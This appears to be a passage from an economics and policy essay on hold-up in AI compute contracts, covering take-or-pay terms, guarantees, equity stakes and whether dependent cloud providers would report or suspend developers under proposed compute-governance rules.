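Scarcity and specificity affect the illustrative case differently. The $23.5bn range assumes that the provider could find another tenant only at $7bn and that the developer could not replace the cluster for less than $11bn. Both could be true only if the cluster suited this developer much better than anyone else. The Colossus deal suggests that this is unusual for clusters of Nvidia chips. The next table, which also uses invented figures, compares the illustrative case with two in which the cluster is ordinary. In all three, moving the software costs the developer $1bn.

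| Situation | Provider's next tenant | Developer's replacement | Possible rent, $bn a year | Width of the range over four years, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster suits one developer | $7bn a year, after six months | $11bn a year, after a year | 6.1 to 12.0 | 23.5 |
| An ordinary cluster in a shortage | $11bn a year, after one month | $11bn a year, after a year | 10.8 to 12.0 | 4.9 |
| An ordinary cluster in a glut | $7bn a year, after six months | $7bn a year, after one month | 6.1 to 7.4 | 5.1 |

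Specificity widens the range, while scarcity moves a much narrower range up or down. In the shortage, the provider would gain about $3bn by replacing the developer, and the developer would lose $8bn, so only the developer is dependent. This is the unequal dependence that Nooteboom described. In the glut, the developer would gain about $10bn by leaving, and the provider would lose $15.5bn.

So the objection is largely right about 2026, because most of what a developer had to fear from its providers came from the shortage. But an existing customer still had more to lose than a newcomer. In the shortage case, a newcomer would pay $11bn a year, while the existing developer would pay up to $12bn to avoid interrupting its work for a year and moving its software. The rise to $11bn is the market price, and the further $1bn is open to hold-up.

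The current rent of $10bn is below the whole range in the shortage and above it in the glut. In each case, one side would be better off leaving the deal and stays only because the contract binds it.

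## How contracts, guarantees and shared ownership limit hold-up

An unwilling party will keep a contract only if it would lose more by breaking it. Courts impose part of that loss, but slowly, so companies often add something that a party would lose at once if it broke the contract. In a 1983 article, Williamson called these hostages, after the relatives whom rulers handed over to make a treaty believable.

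Suppose a supplier spends $100 on a mould that fits only one customer's part. Without a hostage, such as a deposit it would forfeit, the customer could cancel, or threaten to, just to save a dollar. If the deposit is $100, the customer will cancel only when cancelling saves it more than the supplier loses.

Williamson also noticed that the holder of a valuable hostage is tempted to find an excuse to keep it. The best hostage is therefore something that its giver would hate to lose and its holder cannot use. Cash is a poor hostage because the holder can spend it. Software that a developer has tuned for one provider's chips is better, since it is worth a lot to the developer and almost nothing to the provider.

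### Take-or-pay

An enforceable take-or-pay contract makes a developer's threat to leave pointless. In the illustrative case, a developer without a binding contract could push its annual rent down from $10bn towards $6.1bn. Under a take-or-pay contract, it would owe the remaining $40bn even if it left, and would also have to pay for a replacement cluster.

Anthropic's filings for its share offering contain the clearest public examples. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic must spend minimum amounts with Microsoft until May 2033, Google until July 2033 and Amazon until April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, although it can also cancel the parts of the Microsoft agreement that cover capacity Microsoft never delivers.

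According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), an amended filing put Anthropic's minimum payments at $121.3bn to Google, $110.0bn to Amazon and $44.9bn to Microsoft, or $276.2bn in total. Anthropic pays only as the capacity arrives, so the minimums do little to protect a provider whose site is late.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much looser. They could be worth up to $120.5bn, but their fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After that, the 90-day notice period protects only about $9bn of rent.

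AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $441.7bn of Anthropic's $671.5bn in signed contracts as non-cancellable. OpenAI has signed contracts worth $730.4bn, but most have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its $300bn contract with Oracle it would owe if it cancelled.

A developer that wants to leave will look for a way around the clause. Quinn Emanuel expects customers to argue that the provider delivered late, the service was poor, the technology had become obsolete, or an event outside their control excused them. A suspension ordered by law could raise a similar dispute. Some of these complaints will be genuine. For example, a provider that delivers a slow network six months late has a weaker claim to the rent.

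### Damages and insolvency

Even with an enforceable contract, a provider can collect only what the developer has. If the developer in the illustrative case left, a court would probably start from the provider's actual loss when calculating damages. That loss is $15.5bn, the agreed rent minus the income from reletting. A take-or-pay clause may entitle the provider to more. Either way, a solvent developer would gain nothing by leaving. But a developer with too little money to pay the full claim can make the provider choose between accepting a lower rent and recovering only part of what it is owed.

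The provider would earn $24.5bn over the four years by reletting the cluster. The lowest total rent it should accept from the developer is that amount plus any damages it could recover.

| Damages the provider could recover, $bn | Lowest rent worth accepting, $bn a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 8.6 |
| 15.5 | 10.0 |

A developer could exaggerate its difficulties to get a reduction, but bankruptcy would usually wipe out its shareholders, so the threat of bankruptcy is believable only when they have little left to lose.

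American bankruptcy law lets a failed company abandon a continuing contract, which leaves the other side with a claim for damages that usually ranks alongside those of other unsecured creditors. It also limits a landlord's claim for future rent to one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. A landlord whose tenant failed with 15 years left on the lease could claim about two and a quarter years' rent, and might receive only part of that.

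Large take-or-pay contracts have gone wrong before, in the American natural gas industry. Around 1980, pipeline companies agreed to pay for gas at high prices whether or not they took it, and demand then fell. They could not pay everything they owed, and producers settled many of the claims for far less than face value.

Anthropic could not plausibly claim in late 2026 that it was unable to pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its funds at $131bn, nearly half of the $276.2bn in minimum payments it owes over several years. But its total compute commitments are roughly $800bn, and most of its income is less secure than its costs. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that about 80% of its first-half revenue of $16.28bn came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of its customers can cut back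 or leave with little or no notice. If they did so in a general slump, Anthropic would be least able to pay just when its providers would find it hardest to rent the capacity to others. Take-or-pay therefore protects providers well against a developer that wants a better deal, but much less against one that is failing.

### Prepayment and credit

Prepayment solves the problem of collecting damages, because the provider already has the money. If the developer in the illustrative case had paid $15.5bn in advance and would forfeit that sum by leaving, the provider would lose nothing from its departure.

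The developer might then lose its prepayment if the provider went bankrupt, or face a demand for higher rent from a provider that already held its cash. The two sides can limit this danger by counting part of the prepayment towards each month's rent, so that the balance the provider holds shrinks along with its exposure.

A developer can also reduce the provider's exposure by owning the equipment the provider would find hardest to reuse. Klein notes that General Motors bought and owned the tools and dies that Fisher Body used to make General Motors' car bodies. Oracle's customers do something similar when they supply their own chips, though standard chips are far easier to reuse than dies.

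Amazon holds $6.2bn of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. Zinner reports that when the loans mature, Amazon can choose to recover the money by withholding some of what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This safeguard, called set-off, might let Amazon recover the money without waiting for a court judgment.

Other suppliers have taken on more exposure by lending to their customers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42bn of Anthropic's notes as rent for equipment. Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash, so it cannot spend it with a rival supplier. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. Over five years, $1bn of unpaid rent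 would grow to about $1.56bn at 9% or $1.90bn at 13%.

The higher rate discourages a breach, but it is worth little if Anthropic cannot repay. Microsoft has a smaller exposure of this kind. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0bn at the end of June 2026, about three months of Microsoft's revenue from the relationship. That debt could make Microsoft slower to cut OpenAI off in a dispute.

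### Guarantees from stronger companies

When the customer may be unable to pay, a financially stronger company can promise to pay instead. Google did this for a data centre in Barker, New York. TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, borrowed $3.2bn at 7.75% to build it and will lease it for ten years to Fluidstack, a specialised compute provider. If Fluidstack defaults or becomes insolvent, Google will pay a termination fee or take over the leases. In return, Google received the right to acquire up to 14% of TeraWulf. Quinn Emanuel reports that Google has promised more than $5bn through similar arrangements.

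Fluidstack can still threaten to leave, but the guarantee should make the threat harmless to TeraWulf. Google would bear the cost if Fluidstack left, so it has a reason to keep Fluidstack in the deal or find another use for the building.

However, Google's promise takes effect only after TeraWulf finishes the building and the lease begins, according to Quinn Emanuel's March 2026 description of the terms. If construction runs more than 180 days late, Fluidstack can terminate the lease and Google owes nothing. The promise therefore does not protect TeraWulf's lenders while TeraWulf is spending their money on construction. A tenant that wanted better terms would have its best opportunity to seek them if the project fell more than six months behind.

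Meta used a different kind of guarantee for Hyperion, its planned campus in Louisiana. A separate company, owned 20% by Meta and 80% by Blue Owl, owns the site and raised about $27bn in loans and $3bn in equity. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years and can renew. Such a short lease would normally leave the owner badly exposed, because Meta could demand a lower rent at the first renewal. To prevent this, Meta guaranteed the campus's residual value (what it is worth if Meta leaves) and could have to pay up to $28bn.

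In a simplified example, suppose Meta has guaranteed that the campus will be worth $28bn, and it would be worth only $20bn to anyone else. If Meta left, it would owe the $8bn difference between the campus's value with and without Meta, which is essentially the quasi-rent. Threatening to leave would therefore gain it nothing. Part ownership also helps a little, because if Meta forced the rent down by $1bn a year, it would lose $200m of that as a 20% owner.

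The two sides could still disagree about the $20bn. Quinn Emanuel doubts that a purpose-built AI campus has meaningful comparables, and expects disputes over who appraises it and whether Meta declined to renew in good faith. Meta can probably afford the payment, so a dispute over valuation is more likely than insolvency.

### General Motors and Fisher Body

A contract that protects one side from hold-up can leave the other exposed, as in Klein's account of General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 Fisher was about to expand greatly to make closed car bodies for General Motors. Once the plants were built, General Motors could have threatened to buy its bodies elsewhere. To protect Fisher, it promised to buy all its closed bodies from the company for ten years. Because this promise would have let Fisher charge whatever it liked, the two companies also agreed to set the price at Fisher's costs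 plus a margin large enough to give it a normal return on its capital.

In 1922 General Motors asked Fisher to build new body plants beside General Motors' assembly plants. The contract did not cover this, and Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to provide half the capital. The price formula stayed the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the formula gave Fisher an $18 margin on bodies that took $100 of capital to produce, a return of 18%. With General Motors supplying half the capital, Fisher would earn the same $18 on $50, or 36%.

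General Motors had to accept because it had promised not to buy elsewhere. It also owned 60% of Fisher, but those shares were in a five-year voting trust over which Fisher had a veto. In 1925 and 1926 the companies deadlocked over a new plant in Flint for Buick bodies, and Fisher kept supplying the bodies from Detroit at higher cost. General Motors ended the dispute by buying the rest of Fisher, on terms that did not reward Fisher for its earlier gains.

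The economist Ronald Coase rejected this account. He pointed out that Fisher did build its new plants of 1922 to 1924 beside General Motors' factories. More generally, he argued that companies usually behave well because they want future business, and that contracts can deal with the remaining problems.

Klein replies that the location of the plants shows only that Fisher did not carry out its threat. Two well-informed companies would probably put the plants in the right place and fight over who paid for them. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that efficiently located plants are consistent with both accounts. The better evidence for a hold-up is that Fisher received half of its new capital from General Motors and kept the old margin. Klein accepts that contracts and reputation usually work, so the two economists disagree mainly about how often these protections fail.

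A developer that has promised ten years of minimum spending is partly in the position of General Motors. It can buy additional capacity from others, but it still owes the promised money to its provider. If a new training method needs a faster network and the contract does not require one, the provider could refuse to install it unless the developer pays extra, while still charging the full rent. This refusal would not breach the contract, so the developer would have no right to leave.

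Reputation was probably a strong restraint on hold-up in 2026, when both developers and providers were still signing large contracts. In the illustrative case, the developer could save about $3.75bn by renegotiating, but it would lose $4bn if other providers responded by charging it 4% extra on its next $100bn of contracts. This restraint weakens when a company expects to stop growing or to fail.

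The parties can also tie the rent to a published price index, as Klein suggests. If market rents fell from $10bn to $7bn a year, an indexed rent would fall automatically, and the developer would have no reason to threaten to leave. The provider would still lose $3bn a year, which may be why lenders who rely on a fixed rent would dislike indexing. Existing indexes also mostly cover rentals far smaller than a training cluster.

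### Equity stakes and exclusivity

A provider that owns part of a developer bears some of the loss when it overcharges that developer. If Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, overcharged it by $1bn, Microsoft's stake might lose $270m in value. Microsoft would still gain $730m, so the stake only reduces its incentive to overcharge. Zinner reports that Amazon's ownership of Anthropic is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although either company can waive its cap. Stakes of that size would reduce the gain from a $1bn overcharge by only about $120m for Amazon and $150m for Google.

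These stakes give the provider a reason to treat the developer well, but they don't restrain the developer, which needs something of its own to lose. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages that depend on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia had planned a comparable deal, investing up to $100bn in OpenAI in step with deployments, but by early 2026 it was reportedly moving towards a $30bn stake without that condition.

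Amazon and Google also attach conditions to their future funding for Anthropic. Amazon will provide up to $15bn more, in $5bn instalments, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google will provide up to $20bn, subject to revenue targets and to conditions in compute agreements with other companies. If Anthropic stopped expanding its use of Amazon's capacity, it could lose access to Amazon's remaining funding without breaching any agreement.

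These investors also cannot easily use votes to keep Anthropic as a customer. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, notes that a class of Anthropic stock held mainly by strategic partners has no vote except where the law requires one. General Motors' experience suggests that even owning most of a company is not enough if the shares do not bring control.

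Microsoft once relied on exclusivity as well, but it gave up its first claim on OpenAI's new work in 2025. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI could serve all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear first on Microsoft's. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap.

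Microsoft should receive this revenue share even if OpenAI earns the money on another company's cloud, so it loses less if OpenAI moves work away. Under the amendment, OpenAI's payments also no longer depend on whether it has achieved artificial general intelligence. Directions on Microsoft (2026) calls that term loosely defined, so the two companies could easily have disputed whether OpenAI had achieved it, with large sums at stake.

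Microsoft still has a lot at stake in its relationship with OpenAI. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) reports that the two companies' agreements brought Microsoft $10bn in one quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue. But Microsoft could survive losing that income, which limits what OpenAI could demand.

Anthropic has not given Amazon comparable rights to its technology, according to *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), which the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner published four days before the Microsoft amendment. The firm thinks the tie between Amazon and Anthropic is mainly technical, and that negotiation cannot undo a technical tie the way it can undo a contract.

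Anthropic tells investors that it manages its computing capacity across four kinds of chip as "a single, fungible pool". Because it is about to sell shares, Anthropic has a reason to play down its dependence on any one supplier, but it has also paid to keep its software running on several kinds of chip. Its $110bn minimum commitment to Amazon probably limits its ability to switch suppliers more than its software does.

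### Assignment and change of control

A developer tied to a long contract could avoid much of the cost if the contract let it transfer or sublet the capacity. Suppose it owes $10bn a year for a cluster it no longer needs, and another company would pay $7bn a year for it. Passing the cluster on would cut the developer's loss from $10bn a year to $3bn.

Providers often restrict such transfers. Mayer Brown's *Portability of AI Compute Infrastructure in AI Acquisitions* (2026) reports that contracts often forbid a customer to assign its rights without the provider's consent, and that many treat a takeover of the customer as an assignment. Some also bar assignment to the provider's competitors, which could exclude several of the few companies able to use a gigawatt of capacity.

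These restrictions protect the provider from having a weaker company take over the debt. They also create a new opportunity for hold-up when the developer wants to merge or be bought, because a provider that can refuse consent at its sole discretion may demand concessions. Some contracts also let the provider demand all the remaining minimum spending at once if a takeover goes ahead without its consent. In the illustrative case, $40bn of future rent would become due immediately.

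A rule that the provider may not unreasonably withhold consent would reduce this leverage. The provider could still reject a buyer with poor credit, but would find it harder to charge for approving a good one.

### Building one's own

A compute provider cannot hold up a developer that owns its cluster. *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2025) formalises Williamson's view of when ownership is worthwhile. In the model, a buyer that needs an expensive asset should own it and employ the supplier if the asset is very specific to the buyer, and should otherwise deal with an independent supplier.

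In the model, ownership has a cost as well as a benefit. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a cluster's ordinary use is worth $10bn a year. A special use that only the developer wants is worth $14bn in half of all years and $8bn in the others. Nobody can specify the right use in advance, and haggling over a change wastes a quarter of the gain from it.

An independent provider prefers ordinary use, so the developer must haggle in the years when special use is better, which wastes a quarter of $4bn in half of all years, or an average of $500m a year. A developer that owns the cluster prefers special use, so the staff who run it must argue for a change when ordinary use is better, which wastes a quarter of $2bn in the other years, or $250m a year. Ownership is better in this case. If special use were worth $14bn in only one year out of four, the average waste would be $250m under an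 independent provider and $375m under ownership, so renting would be better.

In these examples, when only one supplier is practical, the developer should own the cluster if special use is worth more than ordinary use on average. Many developers can use the same Nvidia cluster, so under this rule a developer has little reason to own one just to avoid hold-up. The case for ownership would be stronger for a cluster built around the developer's own chips.

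OpenAI tried to build its own sites but could not borrow cheaply enough. According to Tom's Hardware, it compromised with the investment company SoftBank over a one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, that both wanted to own. In January 2026 the two companies each invested $500m in SB Energy, which will build and operate the campus. OpenAI controls the design, including the cooling, the power system and the arrangement of the chips.

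OpenAI gets a campus that fits its needs without owning it, while SB Energy bears the risk that the design will suit the next tenant less well. OpenAI's $500m investment in SB Energy partly offsets this risk, because OpenAI's shares would lose value if it treated SB Energy badly. But the investment is small compared with the cost of a one-gigawatt site, so SB Energy would need other protection if the design proved hard to reuse.

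Ownership also leaves the developer with the whole loss if it builds the wrong thing. xAI's Colossus was free from hold-up by a provider, but its owner ended up renting the site to a competitor.

### Comparing the deals

Joskow found that coal contracts were longer when the investments behind them were more specific. The public terms of AI deals allow an informal version of his test. In the table, hardware counts as custom if only one cloud company generally offers it. The last two deals are building leases, so their lengths cannot be compared directly with those of the contracts for computing capacity.

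| Deal | Length or end date | Hardware or building | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon | April 2036 | Custom (Trainium) | $110.0bn minimum, equity, funding tied to capacity, set-off |
| Anthropic and Google | July 2033 | Custom (TPUs) | $121.3bn minimum, equity, conditional funding |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | May 2033 | Standard | $44.9bn minimum, equity |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | 2029 | Standard | Short fixed periods, then 90 days' notice |
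| OpenAI and Oracle | Five years | Standard | Shared cost overruns; cancellation terms not public |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Not public for the $250bn | Mostly standard | Equity, revenue share to 2030, licence to 2032 |
| Fluidstack and TeraWulf | Ten years | AI data centre | Google's guarantee, after completion |
| Meta and the owner of Hyperion | Four years, renewable | Campus built for Meta | Guarantee of up to $28bn, 20% ownership |

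The contracts for computing capacity fit the theory loosely. The two for custom chips have the latest end dates and large minimums, while the SpaceX agreements, for standard chips at an existing site, are the shortest and easiest to leave. But the Microsoft contract, which is for standard chips, has the same kind of minimum as the Google contract and ends only two months earlier.

Five of these contracts have a known or roughly known end date, assuming Oracle's five-year term starts in 2027. Even if custom hardware had no effect on contract length, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the two custom deals ended last. The custom deals are also far larger than Anthropic's Microsoft contract, and Joskow's theory predicts longer contracts for larger quantities too. Five deals are too few to separate the effect of size from that of custom chips.

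The building leases show why length alone is a poor measure of protection against hold-up. Hyperion's campus was built for one tenant but has the shortest lease in the table. This is consistent with the theory because Meta and its investors agreed the lease together with a $28bn guarantee, which provides protection that would otherwise require a longer lease. Similarly, Anthropic may have signed a long contract with Amazon because it uses Trainium, or adapted its software to Trainium because it expected a long relationship. Amazon's investment could have encouraged both the contract and the adaptation.

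The choice of deals is also skewed. Anthropic appears in four of the eight because it had to publish its terms before selling shares, but it redacted chip prices and the milestones on which Google's and Amazon's funding depends. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Larger supply relationships were more likely to be named, so smaller deals with weaker safeguards could easily be missing.

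## Whether a dependent compute provider would enforce rules on its customer

Minimum payments, prepayments and guarantees protect a compute provider's income from its customer. Compute governance may require the provider to risk that income by telling a government what the customer is doing or by switching off the chips the customer uses.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require compute providers to run know-your-customer checks like those in banking. A provider would verify the identity of any customer whose use of computing power passed a threshold, keep records, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. They thought this would be more precise than export controls on chips, because a provider can cut off a remote user at any time, while an exporter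 can't recall a chip it has shipped.

The threshold would be set in total operations, which providers can estimate from the chip-hours they bill. Suppose it were 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a customer would cross the threshold after roughly 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips for that long would cost about $190m at mid-October 2026 prices, a small part of a leading developer's budget.

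*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) expanded the idea into four roles for providers. As securers, they would protect models from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would log how much computing power each customer used. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and, for example, whether a training run had passed a reporting threshold. As enforcers, they would restrict access for customers that broke the rules, such as a developer without a required licence. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding.

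Heim and colleagues chose compute providers as the point of oversight partly because each one typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator can oversee many developers through a few firms. Having several customers also makes it easier for a provider to refuse one, because it can sell the capacity to others. A provider that has built a campus for one developer would find it much harder to refuse that developer.

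### Provider duties in late 2026

In early December 2026, neither American federal law nor EU law required a compute provider to report or cut off a domestic developer for breaking an AI safety rule. Providers' existing duties concerned foreign customers and cybersecurity.

The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. For a corporate customer, they would have had to identify any individual who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it, according to ETO AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. Gibson Dunn's *US Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) adds that providers would have had to report foreign customers' training of large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department would also have gained the power to restrict foreign access to American cloud services,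 according to the National Law Review (2024). In January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

A stricter rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export-control agency, took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the agency had until then treated renting out computing power as outside export controls, a position it took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not lawfully import.

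Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), overseas data centres need a licence for advanced American chips if they supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the agency's measure of chip power, at one data centre or several linked ones. About 760 H100s would reach it, and renting them would cost roughly $18m a year. The rule also applies when an owner starts serving such a customer after the chips have arrived.

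None of this concerns Oracle's dealings with OpenAI, since OpenAI is American. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, might apply to them. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The order would bind the developer and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer.

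American courts use similar words in injunctions to bind people who knowingly help someone disobey, so the clause would probably bind a provider that kept supplying computing power to a suspended training run. But the clause does not name compute providers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, lists no separate duty for them. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless this Congress passes it.

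Other American measures also focus on developers. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes an executive order under which developers may offer models to the government for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. California nearly imposed duties on providers in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers and be able to shut down those customers' training runs, but the governor vetoed it.

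The EU's AI Act likewise puts its duties on the company that develops a general-purpose model. That company must notify the European Commission when a model crosses a computing threshold, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model. A separate cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires cloud and data-centre companies to secure their systems and report serious incidents. EU law therefore gives these companies the role that Heim and colleagues call "securer", but not the role of "enforcer".

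### The argument from dependence

The case against relying on providers has four steps:

1. Enforcing a rule on a developer requires its provider to report it or cut it off.
2. A provider that relies on the developer for much of its income loses heavily by doing so.
3. The provider will therefore delay, report less than it should, or lobby against the rule.
4. Developers will expect this, which makes the rule less credible.

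The first step is too strong, because the laws above mostly impose duties on developers, and a government can fine or prosecute a developer without anyone else's help. Providers matter most when a developer hides what it is doing or refuses to stop.

Some developers have no outside compute provider. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and xAI did the same at Colossus. Heim and colleagues would treat a company that supplies its own compute as a provider, so that it could not escape the rules by calling its use internal. There would still be no independent check, because the same executives would decide whether to train the model and whether to report it. Oracle may be reluctant to enforce the rules on OpenAI, but it has more reason to do so than Google has to enforce them on itself.

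A developer that splits its work among several providers makes each one less dependent on it, but each also sees less of the work. If four providers each host a quarter of a run of 10²⁶ operations, each share could fall below the reporting threshold. Egan and Heim recommend that providers share information to address this, with government guidance on how to do so without breaking competition law. A provider that hosts the whole run sees all of it but has much more to lose by reporting it.

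Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell training from inference and measure how much computing power a job uses. But without access to the customer's code and data, even a provider with only one customer cannot tell what data the developer trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. A provider could therefore enforce a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a rule about how to test the finished model.

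### What it costs to report a customer

Reporting on a customer would cost the provider far less than cutting it off, but the second step treats the two as equally costly. Sending a government a monthly record of chip-hours might cost a few million dollars a year, whereas cutting off the customer would put $10bn of rent at risk in the illustrative case.

The larger cost of a report to the provider is the risk of a suspension. A 90-day suspension of a cluster that rents for $10bn a year would cost the provider about $2.5bn if the rent stopped too. Suppose a provider must report only when it suspects wrongdoing, and one such report in ten (an invented figure) leads to a suspension. Each report then costs the provider $250m on average. If providers instead had to report every run above a threshold, and one report in a thousand led to a suspension, the average cost would be $2.5m.

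Automatic reports therefore suit a dependent provider better than reports based on suspicion, and they leave less to its judgement. A regulator can see that a routine report is missing but may never learn that a provider had private doubts. Gibson Dunn notes that the 2024 proposal would have counted wilful blindness as knowledge of a transaction, though wilful blindness is still harder to prove than a missing report is to notice.

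When compute is scarce, permanently cutting off a developer costs the provider less, because another tenant may be waiting. Scarcity helps less with a temporary suspension. If the developer has a right to return after 90 days, the provider can't promise the cluster to anyone else beyond that date, and few customers would move a large workload in for three months. The provider could therefore lose the full rent during the suspension, even in a market where it could easily replace the developer permanently.

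### How much choice the provider has

A legal order to stop a training run removes most of the discretion that the third step assumes. Openly ignoring it would put executives as well as the company at serious risk. Wilfully violating an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would be a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $1m fine and ten years in prison, according to PolicyRisk. An executive is unlikely to accept that risk to protect the company's rent.

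The remaining choices are less visible. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend part of a developer's work on a model, such as internal use for a particular purpose. If the provider could not tell which jobs involved that model, it would have to trust the developer's description or stop the whole cluster. Trusting the developer would preserve the rent, and the provider could truthfully say that it had no proof of a violation.

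A partial order would also cost the provider less. A developer that had to stop work on one model could run another on the cluster and keep paying rent. If only a quarter of the cluster stood idle and the developer stopped paying for only that part, a 90-day order would cost the provider about $600m. A full shutdown is the most enforceable order, but it would also cost the provider the most.

A provider can also try to stop a rule before it applies. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Oracle was among its most public critics. Morrison Foerster recounts that the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and allied governments. This is evidence that providers lobby when a rule threatens their sales, but it is weaker evidence about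 dependence, because Oracle objected to losing foreign markets in general rather than one customer.

A bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 might make it easier for dependent providers to argue against suspensions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a court to block a model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer, its users and the public. Providers are not on that list, but a developer could argue that the provider's lenders and employees are members of the public who would suffer. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the secretary issue an order first and defend it afterwards.

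### The fine that makes compliance worthwhile

Suppose a provider considers only money. Complying costs it *C*. If it disobeys, authorities catch it with probability *p* and fine it *F*. It complies when the expected fine, *pF*, is greater than *C*.

In the illustrative case, *C* is the $2.5bn of rent lost in a 90-day suspension. If authorities catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed $5bn.

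The suspension might also ruin the developer. The provider would then lose about $15.5bn, as calculated earlier. A 20% chance of this adds $3.1bn to the cost of complying, for a total of $5.6bn, and the fine must exceed about $11bn. (With three months of the contract already gone, the later loss would be a little under $15bn, which barely changes the answer.)

| Terms of the suspension | Cost of complying, $bn | Fine needed if authorities catch half of violations, $bn | Fine needed if they catch nine in ten, $bn |
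|---|---|---|---|
| Rent stops, developer survives | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| Rent stops, 20% chance the developer fails | 5.6 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| Rent stays due, developer survives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rent stays due, 20% chance the developer fails | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.4 |

These figures assume that a provider caught disobeying faces only the fine. If the authorities also impose the suspension when they catch the provider, disobeying gives it only a chance of avoiding the suspension. With a 50% chance of detection, the thresholds in the first two rows halve, to $2.5bn and $5.6bn.

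An ownership stake, by contrast, gives the provider a reason not to suspend the developer. If the suspension took $50bn off the developer's value, a provider with a 12% stake would lose another $6bn, and the threshold in the first row would rise from $5bn to $17bn. But an owner would also suffer if the developer's model caused a disaster, so it might favour a suspension it believed was justified.

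Proposed fines for breaking AI safety orders are much smaller than these thresholds. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan puts the maximum civil penalty for breaching an emergency order at $10m per violation per day, or $900m for one violation lasting 90 days. The cluster earns about $27m a day, so the fine for a single violation would be less than the rent even if detection were certain. The fine would exceed the rent only for clusters earning less than about $3.7bn a year. If the government could prove three separate violations a day, the fines would slightly exceed this cluster's rent, but it isn't clear how a court would count violations.

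California's vetoed bill was much weaker on this point. It capped a cluster operator's penalties for a set of related violations at $10m, or about nine hours of rent in the illustrative case.

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. If the same limit applied to compute providers, Oracle's maximum fine would have been about $2bn on its fiscal 2026 revenue. A specialised provider that earned $10bn a year, all from one developer, would face at most $300m. Compared with what a provider would lose by suspending its customer, a fine based on turnover is therefore smallest for the provider that depends most on that customer. Raising the percentage would help only up to a point, because a provider with little equity could not pay an $11bn fine.

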